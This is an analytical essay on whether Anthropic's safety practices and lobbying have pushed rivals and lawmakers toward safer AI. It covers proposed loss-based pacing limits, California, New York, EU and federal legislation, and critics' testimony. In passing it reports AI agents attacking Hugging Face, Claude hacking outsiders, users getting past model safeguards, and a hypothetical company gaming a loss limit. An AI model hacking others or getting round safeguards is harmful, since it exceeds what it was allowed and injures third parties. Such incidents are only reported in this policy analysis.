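These objections are sensible, but Pachocki raised the first one himself and suggested using loss alongside other measurements. The two scientists' views are therefore closer than a headline about rival proposals would suggest. Before Kaplan replied, Zarkesh had predicted that people could make reasonable arguments against almost any mechanism, and that Anthropic might struggle to separate those arguments from its competitive interests. Kaplan's reply doesn't prove that this happened, since a disinterested scientist could have written it.

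Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), who have less to gain from the idea, agree in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that companies could cheat. In their most far-fetched example, a company builds a highly capable model that never uses the letter Z, which makes its loss infinite on any text that contains one. They also worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them, so progress could jump as soon as someone abandoned the limit. They would still welcome the limit, even in its simple form, if a reasonable third party judged compliance, because it would slow progress now and companies could improve it later.

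So far, neither company has proposed a binding numerical limit on itself, or an outsider to decide when a model has exceeded it. Each measures loss on its own code, so their two published curves can be compared only by how steeply they fall. Kaplan says Anthropic will share data with OpenAI and others, which could make the curves comparable fairly quickly. Agreeing to limits may take longer, partly because, as Amodei notes, some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult without government support.

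A real match would require both companies to report the same measurements and hold back a model when it reached an agreed limit. Anthropic expects to begin its delayed training run in January. Unless the two companies agree on a limit before then, the next generation of Claude will start training without one.

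## Laws, lobbying and who shaped them

A company can drop a voluntary safeguard at any time, and its rivals don't have to adopt it. A law binds even the companies slowest to adopt safeguards, at least within its jurisdiction, so it could fix the weakness Adler saw in relying on a race to the top. Anthropic hoped its RSP would inform such laws, and believes it did in California, New York and the European Union.

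Three questions help to decide how much credit Anthropic deserves for a law:

1. Did lawmakers copy what companies were already doing?
2. Did Anthropic's support change the outcome, meaning either whether the law passed or what it contained?
3. Does the law require more than companies were already doing?

A law that copies the leading companies' practices can't demand much more of them than they already do. It can still do a lot of good if it makes a careless company meet the same standards or stops the leaders from lowering theirs.

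### SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The protocol looked a lot like an RSP, but the bill also had provisions unlike anything a company had accepted. It would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of $500 million in damage, and the original version would have let the state sue before any harm had happened.

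In July 2024 Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it, mainly by removing most of the state's power to enforce it before harm occurred and by dropping a planned new state agency. Wiener made many of the changes in August and publicly credited Anthropic with them, though he said he hadn't accepted everything. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that it wasn't certain. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Elon Musk, who owned xAI, supported it. Newsom vetoed the bill in September, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their uses were.

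Amodei described his side of this in a long post on 7 December 2026, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) reproduces in Chinese. He had concluded that all the large AI companies hated the bill, and that Newsom would almost certainly veto it unless at least one of them was neutral or supportive. For several weeks he spent hours a day drafting alternative versions, writing most of Anthropic's letter and trying to persuade other companies to soften their opposition. He thinks he nearly succeeded.

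Anthropic changed much of the bill's text but didn't change the outcome. Amodei's theory about neutral companies may be right, but Musk's support didn't save the bill, and the amendments didn't address the objection Newsom gave. It's hard to believe Newsom would have signed the stronger original.

By June 2026 Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block a dangerous model before its release, which is close to the power it had asked California to give up. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* explains the change by saying that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. That argument is reasonable, but a state that already had the power in 2024 wouldn't have needed to start debating it in 2026.

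### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics to report on frontier AI, and Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, that followed the report's emphasis on transparency. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report on each new frontier model when they release it, tell the state about catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. The law protects some whistleblowers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

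The legislature wrote in the law's findings that the major developers had already made it an industry best practice to publish frameworks, but that not all of them reported enough. This is about the best evidence there is that voluntary frameworks shaped a law, though the legislature credited the industry and not Anthropic in particular.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, days before the final vote, and was the first large developer to do so. OpenAI had written to Newsom in August asking California to treat companies that met federal or European standards as meeting the state's too. Trade groups representing large technology companies opposed the bill. Anthropic's endorsement meant Wiener could tell Newsom, who had vetoed his last attempt, that a leading AI company thought this one was workable. But Newsom had commissioned the report that the bill drew on, so he may well have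 signed it without Anthropic's support.

Critics say Anthropic supported a watered-down law. A July 2025 version required annual outside audits from 2030, but Wiener had removed that requirement by September. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments also narrowed who qualifies for protection. Amodei says Anthropic wrote a stronger draft early on, which became one of the inputs to the bill. He says the bill's author had to compromise to get at least one other large company to take a neutral position. He doesn't name the company or the clauses it wanted removed.

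Under SB 53, xAI would be breaking California law if it released a model today with no published report, as it did with Grok 4 in July 2025. But each company writes the framework it has to obey, which weakens the law. Anthropic wrote a compliance framework separate from its RSP. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complains, in a list that Mowshowitz reproduces, that this document is weaker than the RSP and contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defends it as necessary for flexibility. Eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic removed the pause commitment from its RSP, and nothing in the law prevented it.

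### New York and Brussels

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it allowed fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's SB 53, removed the ban and cut the largest fine to $3 million. Developers will have to report incidents within 72 hours, much sooner than California requires. The law is due to take effect in January 2027.

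Amodei lists RAISE among the laws Anthropic helped to pass, but that help is hard to see in the public record. Around the time the legislature voted, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the bill was too broad and might threaten smaller companies. One of its sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes, replied that the criticism was wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the version Hochul signed. Anthropic may have helped privately before the signing, and Hochul's or the sponsors' offices could confirm whether it did.

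The European Union's general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but it sets out how developers can meet their legal duties under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026. Under the code's safety chapter, developers of the most capable models should write a safety framework, assess risks before release, usually bring in outside evaluators, secure their models and report serious incidents.

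Independent experts drafted the code over many months and took comments from companies, governments and campaigners. Anthropic said the frameworks required by the code built on its RSP. That may be true, but by then a dozen companies had published frameworks or promised to. OpenAI's announcement that it would sign came ten days before Anthropic's. Google signed, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused, complaining that the code went far beyond the AI Act. The AI Act was already law, so the EU would have needed some kind of code even if Anthropic had opposed one.

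The code may also have influenced what companies do, rather than the other way around. It requires developers to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, and two months later Google DeepMind added that risk to its framework. Google DeepMind could not have copied this from Anthropic, which had no such threshold.

| Law | Copied company practice? | Did Anthropic's support change the outcome? | Requires more than companies did? |
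| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Partly | Changed the text but not the result | Yes |
| SB 53 | Yes | Possibly | A little, mainly incident reports and penalties |
| RAISE Act | Yes, by way of SB 53 | Little public sign of it | A little, mainly faster incident reports |
| EU code | Largely | Probably not | Somewhat, by covering more risks and asking for outside evaluators |

The table supports Karnofsky's concession that laws require a policy but no specific ambitious safeguards. SB 1047, which did not become law, came closest to setting a safety standard.

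Some states have since tried to go further. Amodei says SB 53 made it possible for Anthropic to push stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and that the company played a key role in an Illinois law, SB 315, which he calls the strongest in the country. The Massachusetts bill would make large developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months, a schedule no company was already following. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic is at odds with its two closest rivals over the bill. If it passes and the sponsors say they needed Anthropic, it would be the first clear yes to both the second and third questions.

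### Washington in 2026

Amodei says Anthropic's federal work was defensive for most of 2025 and 2026. Opponents of regulation wanted Congress to override state AI laws, often without putting much in their place. Amodei publicly opposed a ten-year ban on such laws in June 2025, and the Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. Anthropic can't have been decisive with a margin that large, though it may have contributed to it. Anthropic gave a stronger sign of sincerity than an essay in February 2026, when it donated $20 million to a group opposing Leading the Future, a well-funded political committee that fights AI regulation and has OpenAI's president among its donors.

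In his June essay, Amodei asked for much more than transparency. Under his proposal, independent testers would examine the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. Amodei compared this to how the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft, and he says Anthropic was the first large AI company to support such a system and that nobody pressed it to do so. The same month, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reported that the company had asked Congress to leave state rules alone unless Congress passed a "rigorous" federal law.

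The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced with several colleagues on 23 July. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers, and would replace differing state rules with national standards. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing AI systems, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*.

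Progress on AI legislation has been slow. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that eleven AI bills had cleared House committees by mid-September but none had reached the floor. At the end of November, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) described American legislation as largely stalled. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and any bill Congress hasn't passed by then will have to start again.

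### The leaked draft

On 16 October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to congressional offices. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. It was also weaker than what Anthropic had publicly asked for four months earlier.

| | Anthropic's public position, June 2026 | The leaked draft, as Hashim describes it |
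| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluators | A government agency, or private bodies that the government authorises and inspects | Private evaluators certify themselves, and the Commerce Department can't set standards for them |
| Blocking a model | The government can do it, in light of an outside assessment | The Commerce Department must persuade a federal court, which defers neither to it nor to the evaluators |
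| State laws | Congress should leave them alone unless it passes a rigorous federal law | It overrides SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, and stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

The FRONTIER Act would override the same three laws, so critics who objected only to overriding those laws should object to both bills. Critics considered the leaked draft worse because of the last clause in the table and the court test. Under that test, the judge would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public, but Calvin points out that the draft didn't require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Hashim does think the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security, containment failures and automated AI research.

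Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied within days. He said the draft only translated the company's public framework into legal language at the request of congressional offices, and took its definition of catastrophic risk from California law. He also said Anthropic would revise the preemption section. He defended the court test, saying the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse, but agreed that the bar can't be so high that nobody ever uses that power.

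*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that some AI mistakes can't be undone, so the government should be able to take a model down before arguing the case in court. Mowshowitz notes that the government had already done this once, clumsily. In June, it used export controls to bar foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after someone found a way past Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic had to switch both models off for every customer (Thompson, 2026, *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*). A company that had just been through that would have both good and selfish reasons to want a judge involved.

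In his December post, Amodei goes further than Cimino did and accepts responsibility for two mistakes: packaging the text so that it looked like a complete bill, and writing the preemption too broadly. He says he hadn't read the text because it wasn't a serious attempt to pass a law. He still defends the role of the courts, arguing that an agency with unlimited discretion never has to develop a rigorous process and may approve too much, while one that must justify its decisions to a judge tends to be stricter.

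That may be true of some agencies, but it is hard to reconcile with his own comparison to aircraft. A manufacturer has to convince the aviation regulator that a new aeroplane is safe before anyone flies in it, whereas under the leaked draft the government would have had to convince a court that a model was dangerous. Amodei also insists that Anthropic has always lobbied for exactly what it advocates in public. But the draft and his June essay appear to differ, at least on the evaluators, and neither he nor Cimino explains why.

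### The White House accord and the new principles

While Congress stalled, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the companies committed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord's main advantage over Anthropic's example is that Meta and xAI signed it. But it creates no legal duties, and the Seoul pledge showed how easily a company can break a pledge it has signed. Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering making the terms binding, but it has not announced that it will.

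Two months later Amodei proposed five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) says the proposals got a cold reception outside Anthropic. In his December post he promised to support all five, and to treat federal law mainly as a floor that states may exceed. This promise will be tested if sponsors reintroduce the FRONTIER Act in January with its preemption of state laws intact, because Anthropic will then have to oppose that part or break its word.

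### Did Anthropic help or hinder?

The most favorable reading is that a frontier company's support made regulation possible. When every other large developer tells legislators that a bill is unworkable, a developer that already does most of what the bill requires can contradict them. SB 53 fits this reading best, while SB 1047 fits it badly because Anthropic's support was late and hesitant and didn't get the bill enacted.

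Other people think that Anthropic's requests weakened the laws. They did weaken SB 1047, and the only dispute is whether the stronger bill ever had a chance. Amodei is sure that it didn't. He also says that safety advocates did real damage by pushing a bill that was too strong, because it united the opponents who then dominated the politics of 2025 and 2026. But many investors and technology companies had money at stake and would probably have organised against regulation anyway.

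Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, argues more broadly that AI companies, including Anthropic, resisted binding rules by promising to regulate themselves, when they could have asked governments to turn those promises into law. The American timeline gives him some support, since the companies made their promises to the White House in 2023 and the first state law of this kind came more than two years later. But the EU passed the AI Act in 2024 even though the same companies had made the same promises, so voluntary pledges don't always deter legislators. In California, the pledges gave the legislature a model to copy. Tegmark is more clearly right about how ambitious the laws are. Once the companies had written safety frameworks, the obvious step was to require one, and requiring a particular standard of safety came to look extreme.

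The last charge is regulatory capture, in which an industry gets rules that serve its own interests instead of the public's. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but says he has only sought regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage over its competitors. Thompson argues that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favor its own business. Amodei says he read up on the economics of regulatory capture while working on SB 1047 and concluded that the way critics apply it to AI makes basically no sense.

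The simplest form of the charge fails, because companies that want to shut out newcomers ask for rules that newcomers can't afford, and SB 53 spares small developers most of its duties. Karpf makes a subtler argument, that Anthropic already admits embedded evaluators, so a law requiring them would burden its rivals more than it would burden Anthropic. But a company in a race to the top would also ask for laws requiring the good practices it has adopted, because it would want everyone to adopt them. We can therefore infer almost nothing about Anthropic's motives when it asks for rules it already follows. Asking for rules that would hurt it is better evidence, but even a request for a speed limit on AI development is ambiguous, because the limit could hurt the leading company the most or protect its lead.

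The leaked draft's high bar for blocking a model would have protected OpenAI and Google as much as Anthropic, so it would not have given Anthropic an advantage over them. The draft does suggest that Anthropic wanted what any large developer would want on this question.

### Documents that could settle it

Amodei says most of the work happened in private, so public endorsements are a poor guide to it. The most useful documents would be the dated amendments that each company sent to Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53. If Anthropic asked him to keep the audits and another company asked him to delete them, Amodei is right that Anthropic was not the limiting factor. If Anthropic asked for the deletion, or said it would accept it before anyone else objected to the audits, the critics are right. Anthropic could publish its stronger early draft of SB 53 now.

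Notes from the governors' offices would show whether Anthropic's support mattered to the people who decided. A memo recommending that Newsom sign SB 53 because a leading developer had endorsed it would be strong evidence that it did. If the memo mentioned only the academics' report, that would be weaker evidence that it didn't, since the endorsement might have come up in conversation. To test Tegmark's charge, one would look for legislators or officials who shelved a binding proposal and gave the companies' voluntary promises as their reason.

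Motives are harder to judge, but companies usually estimate what a bill will cost them before they take a position on it. If Anthropic's estimates showed that a clause would cost it more than it would cost OpenAI or Google, and it lobbied for the clause anyway, Karpf's explanation would fail for that clause. The Massachusetts bill would be a good place to start, because the three companies disagree about it and presumably all estimated its cost.

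## What insiders, rivals and critics say

Companies rarely publish the memos that would show why they did something, so testimony is often the only public evidence of their motives. The people involved can explain their reasons and describe things nobody wrote down, such as which argument prevailed in a meeting or how worried a chief executive was about falling behind. But many of the people with the most to say about Anthropic have worked there, competed with it or campaigned against it.

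### How to weigh a witness

An opinion is worth more when it is based on something the person saw firsthand. Amodei knows what he tells Anthropic's recruits, but he probably hears only second-hand what OpenAI's managers said afterwards. A former Anthropic researcher can describe how the company reacts when a rival catches up, but usually can't explain why Google changed a policy.

Anthropic's reputation depends on the race to the top, so its chief executive would probably defend the idea whether or not it worked. Suppose he is 95% likely to say that it works if it does, and 90% likely to say so if it doesn't. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that it works should then raise that to only about 51% after hearing him say so. He could still be sincere, because people who have spent years on a strategy tend to believe in it.

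Statements that go against the speaker's own interest or argument deserve extra weight. Amodei admits that being ahead accelerates the field. CA23, who thinks Anthropic's strategy is deeply flawed, grants that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' practices.

People also tend to remember having expected whatever happened, so it helps if they wrote their view down beforehand. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, did so by April 2023, five months before Anthropic published its RSP. A page of online notes titled *Anthropic* (2023) quotes him as worrying that the company's plan relied on trusting its leaders to behave better than everybody else once AI became dangerous. Without that trust, he wrote, Anthropic was only "adding another player to an AI arms race". He was right that it would become a major competitor, but he didn't say what evidence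 would show he was wrong.

### The recruiting claim

Amodei asks recruits to tell rival companies why they chose Anthropic, but he doesn't sit in those companies' meetings, so he doesn't know firsthand how they react. He also says only that rivals become more interested in a practice, which is easier than adopting it.

If rivals respond almost without fail, as Amodei says, and Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, there should be plenty of examples. His November essay gives none, but in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman he cited interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. He said that it often drew people to Anthropic, that he told them to let the other companies know this, and that those companies soon had interpretability teams too.

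The interpretability example is only moderately convincing. OpenAI had an interpretability team before Anthropic existed, led by Chris Olah, who left to help found Anthropic. When OpenAI later put more effort into the subject, it may have been trying to attract recruits or returning to work it had started itself. Interpretability research also doesn't delay a launch or turn customers away, so its spread is weak evidence about whether recruits can persuade a rival to adopt a practice that does.

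Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but sees a flaw. Candidates have to fit Anthropic's culture to get a job there, so they may cite a practice they don't care much about, which gives the company they turned down a false impression of how much the practice matters. Amodei makes his request after candidates have accepted, when they no longer need to impress an interviewer. But he is their new boss, and few people would tell him they came for the money.

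Even a false impression could make a rival safer, at least for a while. But if the rival adopted the practice and still lost as many candidates, it would learn to ignore what candidates say.

There is better evidence that researchers in general can change what a company does. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that top researchers have enormous leverage because so few people can do their jobs. An OpenAI investor said that AI chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep these researchers. OpenAI's employees say they helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI has since backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent auditing in California. Its president, Greg Brockman, also dropped plans to give another $25 million to a political group that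 some OpenAI researchers had criticised.

This supports part of Amodei's theory, because it shows a rival changing an expensive policy that its researchers disliked. But the people who take credit for the change already worked at OpenAI, and nothing in the report suggests they were passing on a message from Anthropic's recruits.

Anthropic may have indirectly helped dissenting researchers at OpenAI. A researcher's threat to resign is more persuasive if they could join another frontier company, especially one that pays well and has a reputation for caring about safety. Anthropic's existence would then put pressure on OpenAI even if no recruit ever explained their decision. Evidence for this would be that Anthropic made offers to these researchers, or that OpenAI's managers feared resignations.

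Other explanations are plausible. Curi's sources say that executives adapted to a political backlash and to safety incidents, and came to see some regulation as inevitable. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* describes OpenAI as rethinking a range of safety strategies in response to fears among its employees and others. An OpenAI spokesperson acknowledged a lot of internal debate but said the company's own technology and how fast it is advancing ultimately drive its policy positions. OpenAI has an interest in saying this, since it wouldn't want to admit that its staff or a competitor had forced it to change.

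Donations provide a similar clue. Pho and Waldron (2026) found in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* that OpenAI's top-donating employees gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York, and to groups backing him. Bores supported states' right to pass AI safety laws, and Brockman wanted him to lose. These employees, who had chosen to work at OpenAI, agreed with Anthropic about regulation, but they may well have held that view before Anthropic took a position.

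Rivals' recruiting records would be a much better test. Most large companies ask candidates why they turned down an offer, so OpenAI and Google could count how many mentioned a particular practice at Anthropic, then check whether they later adopted it themselves. As an invented example, suppose Anthropic had 20 distinctive practices and recruits often cited eight of them. If rivals adopted six of those eight within a year but only three of the other twelve, that would be good evidence for Amodei's claim, though recruits might have cited practices that were already becoming popular.

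Nobody has published records like these, and no manager or recruiter at a rival company seems to have publicly confirmed the story. Amodei could help by naming five practices and the month recruits began to mention each one, without identifying the recruits.

### Calvin's nine items and Amodei's nine decisions

Amodei's most detailed defence of Anthropic's record came in an argument about the leaked draft bill. On 19 October 2026 Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at Encode, wrote that Anthropic's response to the leak was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue, according to Constantin. Calvin listed nine things that made him doubt what kind of company Anthropic was, and Amodei answered two days later. The table below is based on Mowshowitz's summary of both sides.

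| Calvin's item | Amodei's answer |
| --- | --- |
| A team designing Anthropic's own chips | Ordinary business that predates his call to pace the frontier |
| Deals for $500 billion worth of computing power | The same |
| Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks | The same |
| Heavy use of computing power to speed up AI research | The same |
| Version 3.0 of the RSP, which dropped the commitments to slow or stop alone | Necessary for flexibility |
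| A weaker compliance framework with nothing binding on internal deployment | Necessary for flexibility |
| A letter to Congress, later walked back, that blamed a misconfiguration for incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders | Anthropic could have handled it better |
| The comment "you can't do safety from second place", made after the White House accord | The same |
| The leaked draft bill | The same |

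Amodei agreed that some of these were mistakes and took responsibility for the last three. But he thinks a company that never makes mistakes of this kind is probably being too cautious. He also said something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size didn't face harsh criticism almost every day.

His answer to the first four items misses Calvin's point. These are ordinary things for a frontier AI company to do, but critics object to Anthropic being an ordinary one. It doesn't matter much that the projects began before he called for a slower pace, unless he has since scaled them back.

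The comment about second place seems to conflict with Amodei's own view. He wrote a month later that a company can still raise its rivals' standards when it isn't leading, though less powerfully. If he is right, the comment exaggerates the case for staying in the lead.

Amodei then listed nine decisions from the previous year that he said had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer:

- playing a key role in SB 53 and other state laws when regulation was unpopular
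- putting strict biological safeguards on its models
- delaying the general release of Mythos
- publishing *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the June essay that called for stronger regulation
- its clash with the Pentagon
- supporting export controls on AI chips
- refusing to sell to companies based in China
- publishing extensive risk reports and model cards
- contributing 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund

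He said these decisions far outweighed Calvin's list, and added that a determined critic could find an ulterior motive for each of them.

Mowshowitz was delighted that Amodei had answered at length. He accepts that the decisions had real downsides, even if Anthropic had little choice about some of them, and doesn't think any was a nefarious scheme. He calls Anthropic a frustrating company that can be the best available option and still fall short of what the situation requires. He says people's opinion of it depends largely on how hard they expect it to be to make advanced AI safe. In his view, Anthropic looks very good if careful work with present methods is enough, but things look grim for everyone if the problem is much harder than that.

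By December Mowshowitz was applying this to the race to the top itself. He argued that Anthropic's example encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He thinks the better practices don't make up for the race towards superintelligence, because even Anthropic's are "woefully inadequate".

### What a sacrifice can show

A costly decision is evidence of sincerity only if an insincere company would have decided differently. Suppose a safeguard costs a company $200 million in lost sales. A company that cares about safety might think the safeguard is worth $300 million, while one that cares only about its image would gain $100 million from looking responsible. Only the first would adopt the safeguard, so adopting it would be evidence that a company cares about safety. But if looking responsible were worth $250 million in recruits, customers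 and friendly legislators, both companies would adopt it, and the decision would show nothing about their motives.

This creates a problem for Amodei, who argues both that Anthropic's responsible decisions were costly and that responsible practices attract talent and customers. The more the decisions paid for themselves, the weaker they are as evidence that Anthropic is sincere, but the more they lost money, the less reason a rival that cares mainly about profit has to copy them. Both claims can be true, since some decisions might have lost money at first and made money later, and rivals may not all care only about profit. But decisions that lost money aren't evidence that market forces reward safety, and someone who wanted to show that would look for decisions that made money.

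Anthropic could have made every one of these decisions sincerely and still had no effect on anyone else. For example, Anthropic supports export controls, but Mowshowitz says that OpenAI has stopped supporting them, so the gap between the two companies on this issue widened while Anthropic was setting an example.

How OpenAI and Google DeepMind respond to Anthropic's sacrifices is better evidence of a race to the top than the size of those sacrifices. With Mythos, OpenAI copied only the part that required little sacrifice.

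### People who left

Zarkesh's letter is useful because it is fair to both sides. Zarkesh credits Anthropic with setting important precedents for safety and transparency, publishing valuable research and raising awareness of the risks. The letter also describes embedded evaluators, the delay to the next pretraining run and the transfer of researchers to safety work as meaningful sacrifices. Zarkesh still concludes that Anthropic's net impact is hard to justify.

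Zarkesh's most direct evidence is about how Anthropic makes decisions. Many people there think the company is more likely than its competitors to do good, so they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead. Zarkesh gradually became disturbed by how strong the case had to be before Anthropic would risk falling behind.

One of the letter's examples is zero data retention, a promise not to keep what customers type or what the model answers. Keeping that data makes it easier to investigate misuse. According to Zarkesh, Anthropic decided to drop the promise, then reversed its decision because of competitive pressure. If so, Anthropic tried to set a stricter standard, but competition made it back down instead of leading its rivals to adopt the same standard. The example would be stronger if Anthropic had said how many customers threatened to leave and whether it had asked any competitor to make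 the same change.

In the letter, Zarkesh worries less about acceleration than that Anthropic's "dogmatic and hawkish" attitude towards China and its competitors has made cooperation harder. A comparison of safety gained with time lost would miss this harm. If distrust stopped the companies from agreeing on a limit, AI could be more dangerous even if Anthropic had not sped up its arrival at all.

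The incentive to distrust competitors, which Zarkesh sees in the company as a whole, also affects individual employees. People who took the job to do good find it painful to consider that their work may be harmful. Zarkesh says this possibility became harder to dismiss as competitors came to share many of Anthropic's concerns. Zarkesh also admits recognising the full extent of the motivated reasoning only after leaving.

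Anthropic's staff might be biased against OpenAI and still be right about it. Kaplan promised to share data with OpenAI eight days after the letter, which is some evidence that Anthropic can trust a competitor.

Since leaving, Zarkesh has had hundreds of conversations with people at other companies, in AI safety and in the media. Some of them must know whether Anthropic influenced their employers. The letter doesn't report what they thought, or whether rivals came to share Anthropic's concerns because of Anthropic or because they saw their own models improve.

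The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Curi reports that several colleagues who still worked at Anthropic endorsed these concerns, even though people who criticise their employer in public risk their jobs. Their support makes the complaint harder to dismiss as one person's grievance.

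Soon afterwards the journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Amodei replied that Coxon hadn't mainly been expressing concerns about Anthropic. Coxon rejected this almost immediately, so the public should rely on Coxon's own words about the resignation. Those words are relevant to whether Anthropic is safe enough, but they are little evidence of whether OpenAI would be more dangerous if Anthropic had never existed.

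Ivan Vendrov, who worked at Anthropic about three years ago, has a more cynical theory. In *Anthropic are the Good Guys*, Vendrov (2026) describes it as an organisation that accumulates power as long as it can still be seen as the good guys. He thinks Anthropic makes serious sacrifices to live up to that image, and that many people there are wholeheartedly trying to do good. But he says a company of thousands of people can't coordinate around anything as complicated as the actual good, so it aims for the appearance of good.

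In Vendrov's account, the people at Anthropic need to look no worse than Sam Altman. If he is right, the race to the top sets no minimum standard. Anthropic has to improve when OpenAI does to keep its image, but when OpenAI gets worse, Anthropic can get worse too and still look like the responsible one. His direct knowledge is out of date, but outsiders can test the theory, which predicts that Anthropic will weaken its commitments more readily after a competitor has weakened a similar one.

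### Critics who never worked there

Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligent AI. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he says he isn't sure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because you think you can do it more safely than your competitors. But he is confident that anyone who takes on that responsibility must also do everything in their power to change the circumstances that seem to require it. He thinks Anthropic has not done this.

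Soares could accept everything Amodei says about rivals copying Anthropic and still make this argument, because he is asking whether Anthropic has done enough to stop the race, not whether it has made its rivals more careful. He published the argument eleven days before Amodei announced the six-week delay to pretraining. Soares might want more actions like that, though the delay falls far short of everything in Anthropic's power.

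CA23's essay argues that Anthropic's behavior reveals a three-step plan. Under this plan, Anthropic would first race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and spend its lead on alignment research. Finally, it would complete the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, and gamble on a pivotal act, a single decisive action to make the world safe from dangerous AI built by others.

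One of CA23's objections is that Anthropic's lead will probably be less than a month. OpenAI roughly matched Claude Fable 5.2 in about a week, which fits this estimate, but public releases don't show which company has the better unreleased models. If the lead is that short, Anthropic can't pause for long without losing it unless its rivals pause too. Its influence over them would then matter much more than its ability to stay ahead.

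CA23 rejects the strategy, but besides the concession about competitors' practices, it grants that commercial success gives Anthropic a lot of influence over policy and that Anthropic's models show fewer of the ordinary kinds of misalignment than OpenAI's do.

*The MisAnthropic Statement* attracted much more attention. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, organised the statement and published it on 18 November, a day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, weakening its safety pledges, lobbying for self-serving regulation and using its safety branding to court investors and employees. *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) reports that about 430 people had signed by the evening of 19 November.

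The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Lee Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the mathematician Peter Scholze. Most of the signatories have no direct knowledge of how any AI company makes decisions, and the statement relies mainly on information that was already public. Their signatures show that many distinguished people distrust Anthropic, but they add little evidence about its effect on OpenAI.

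Some signatories also have a commercial interest. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, and Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which hosts open models that compete with Claude. They may benefit if customers stop thinking of Anthropic as the safe choice, though this doesn't make them wrong.

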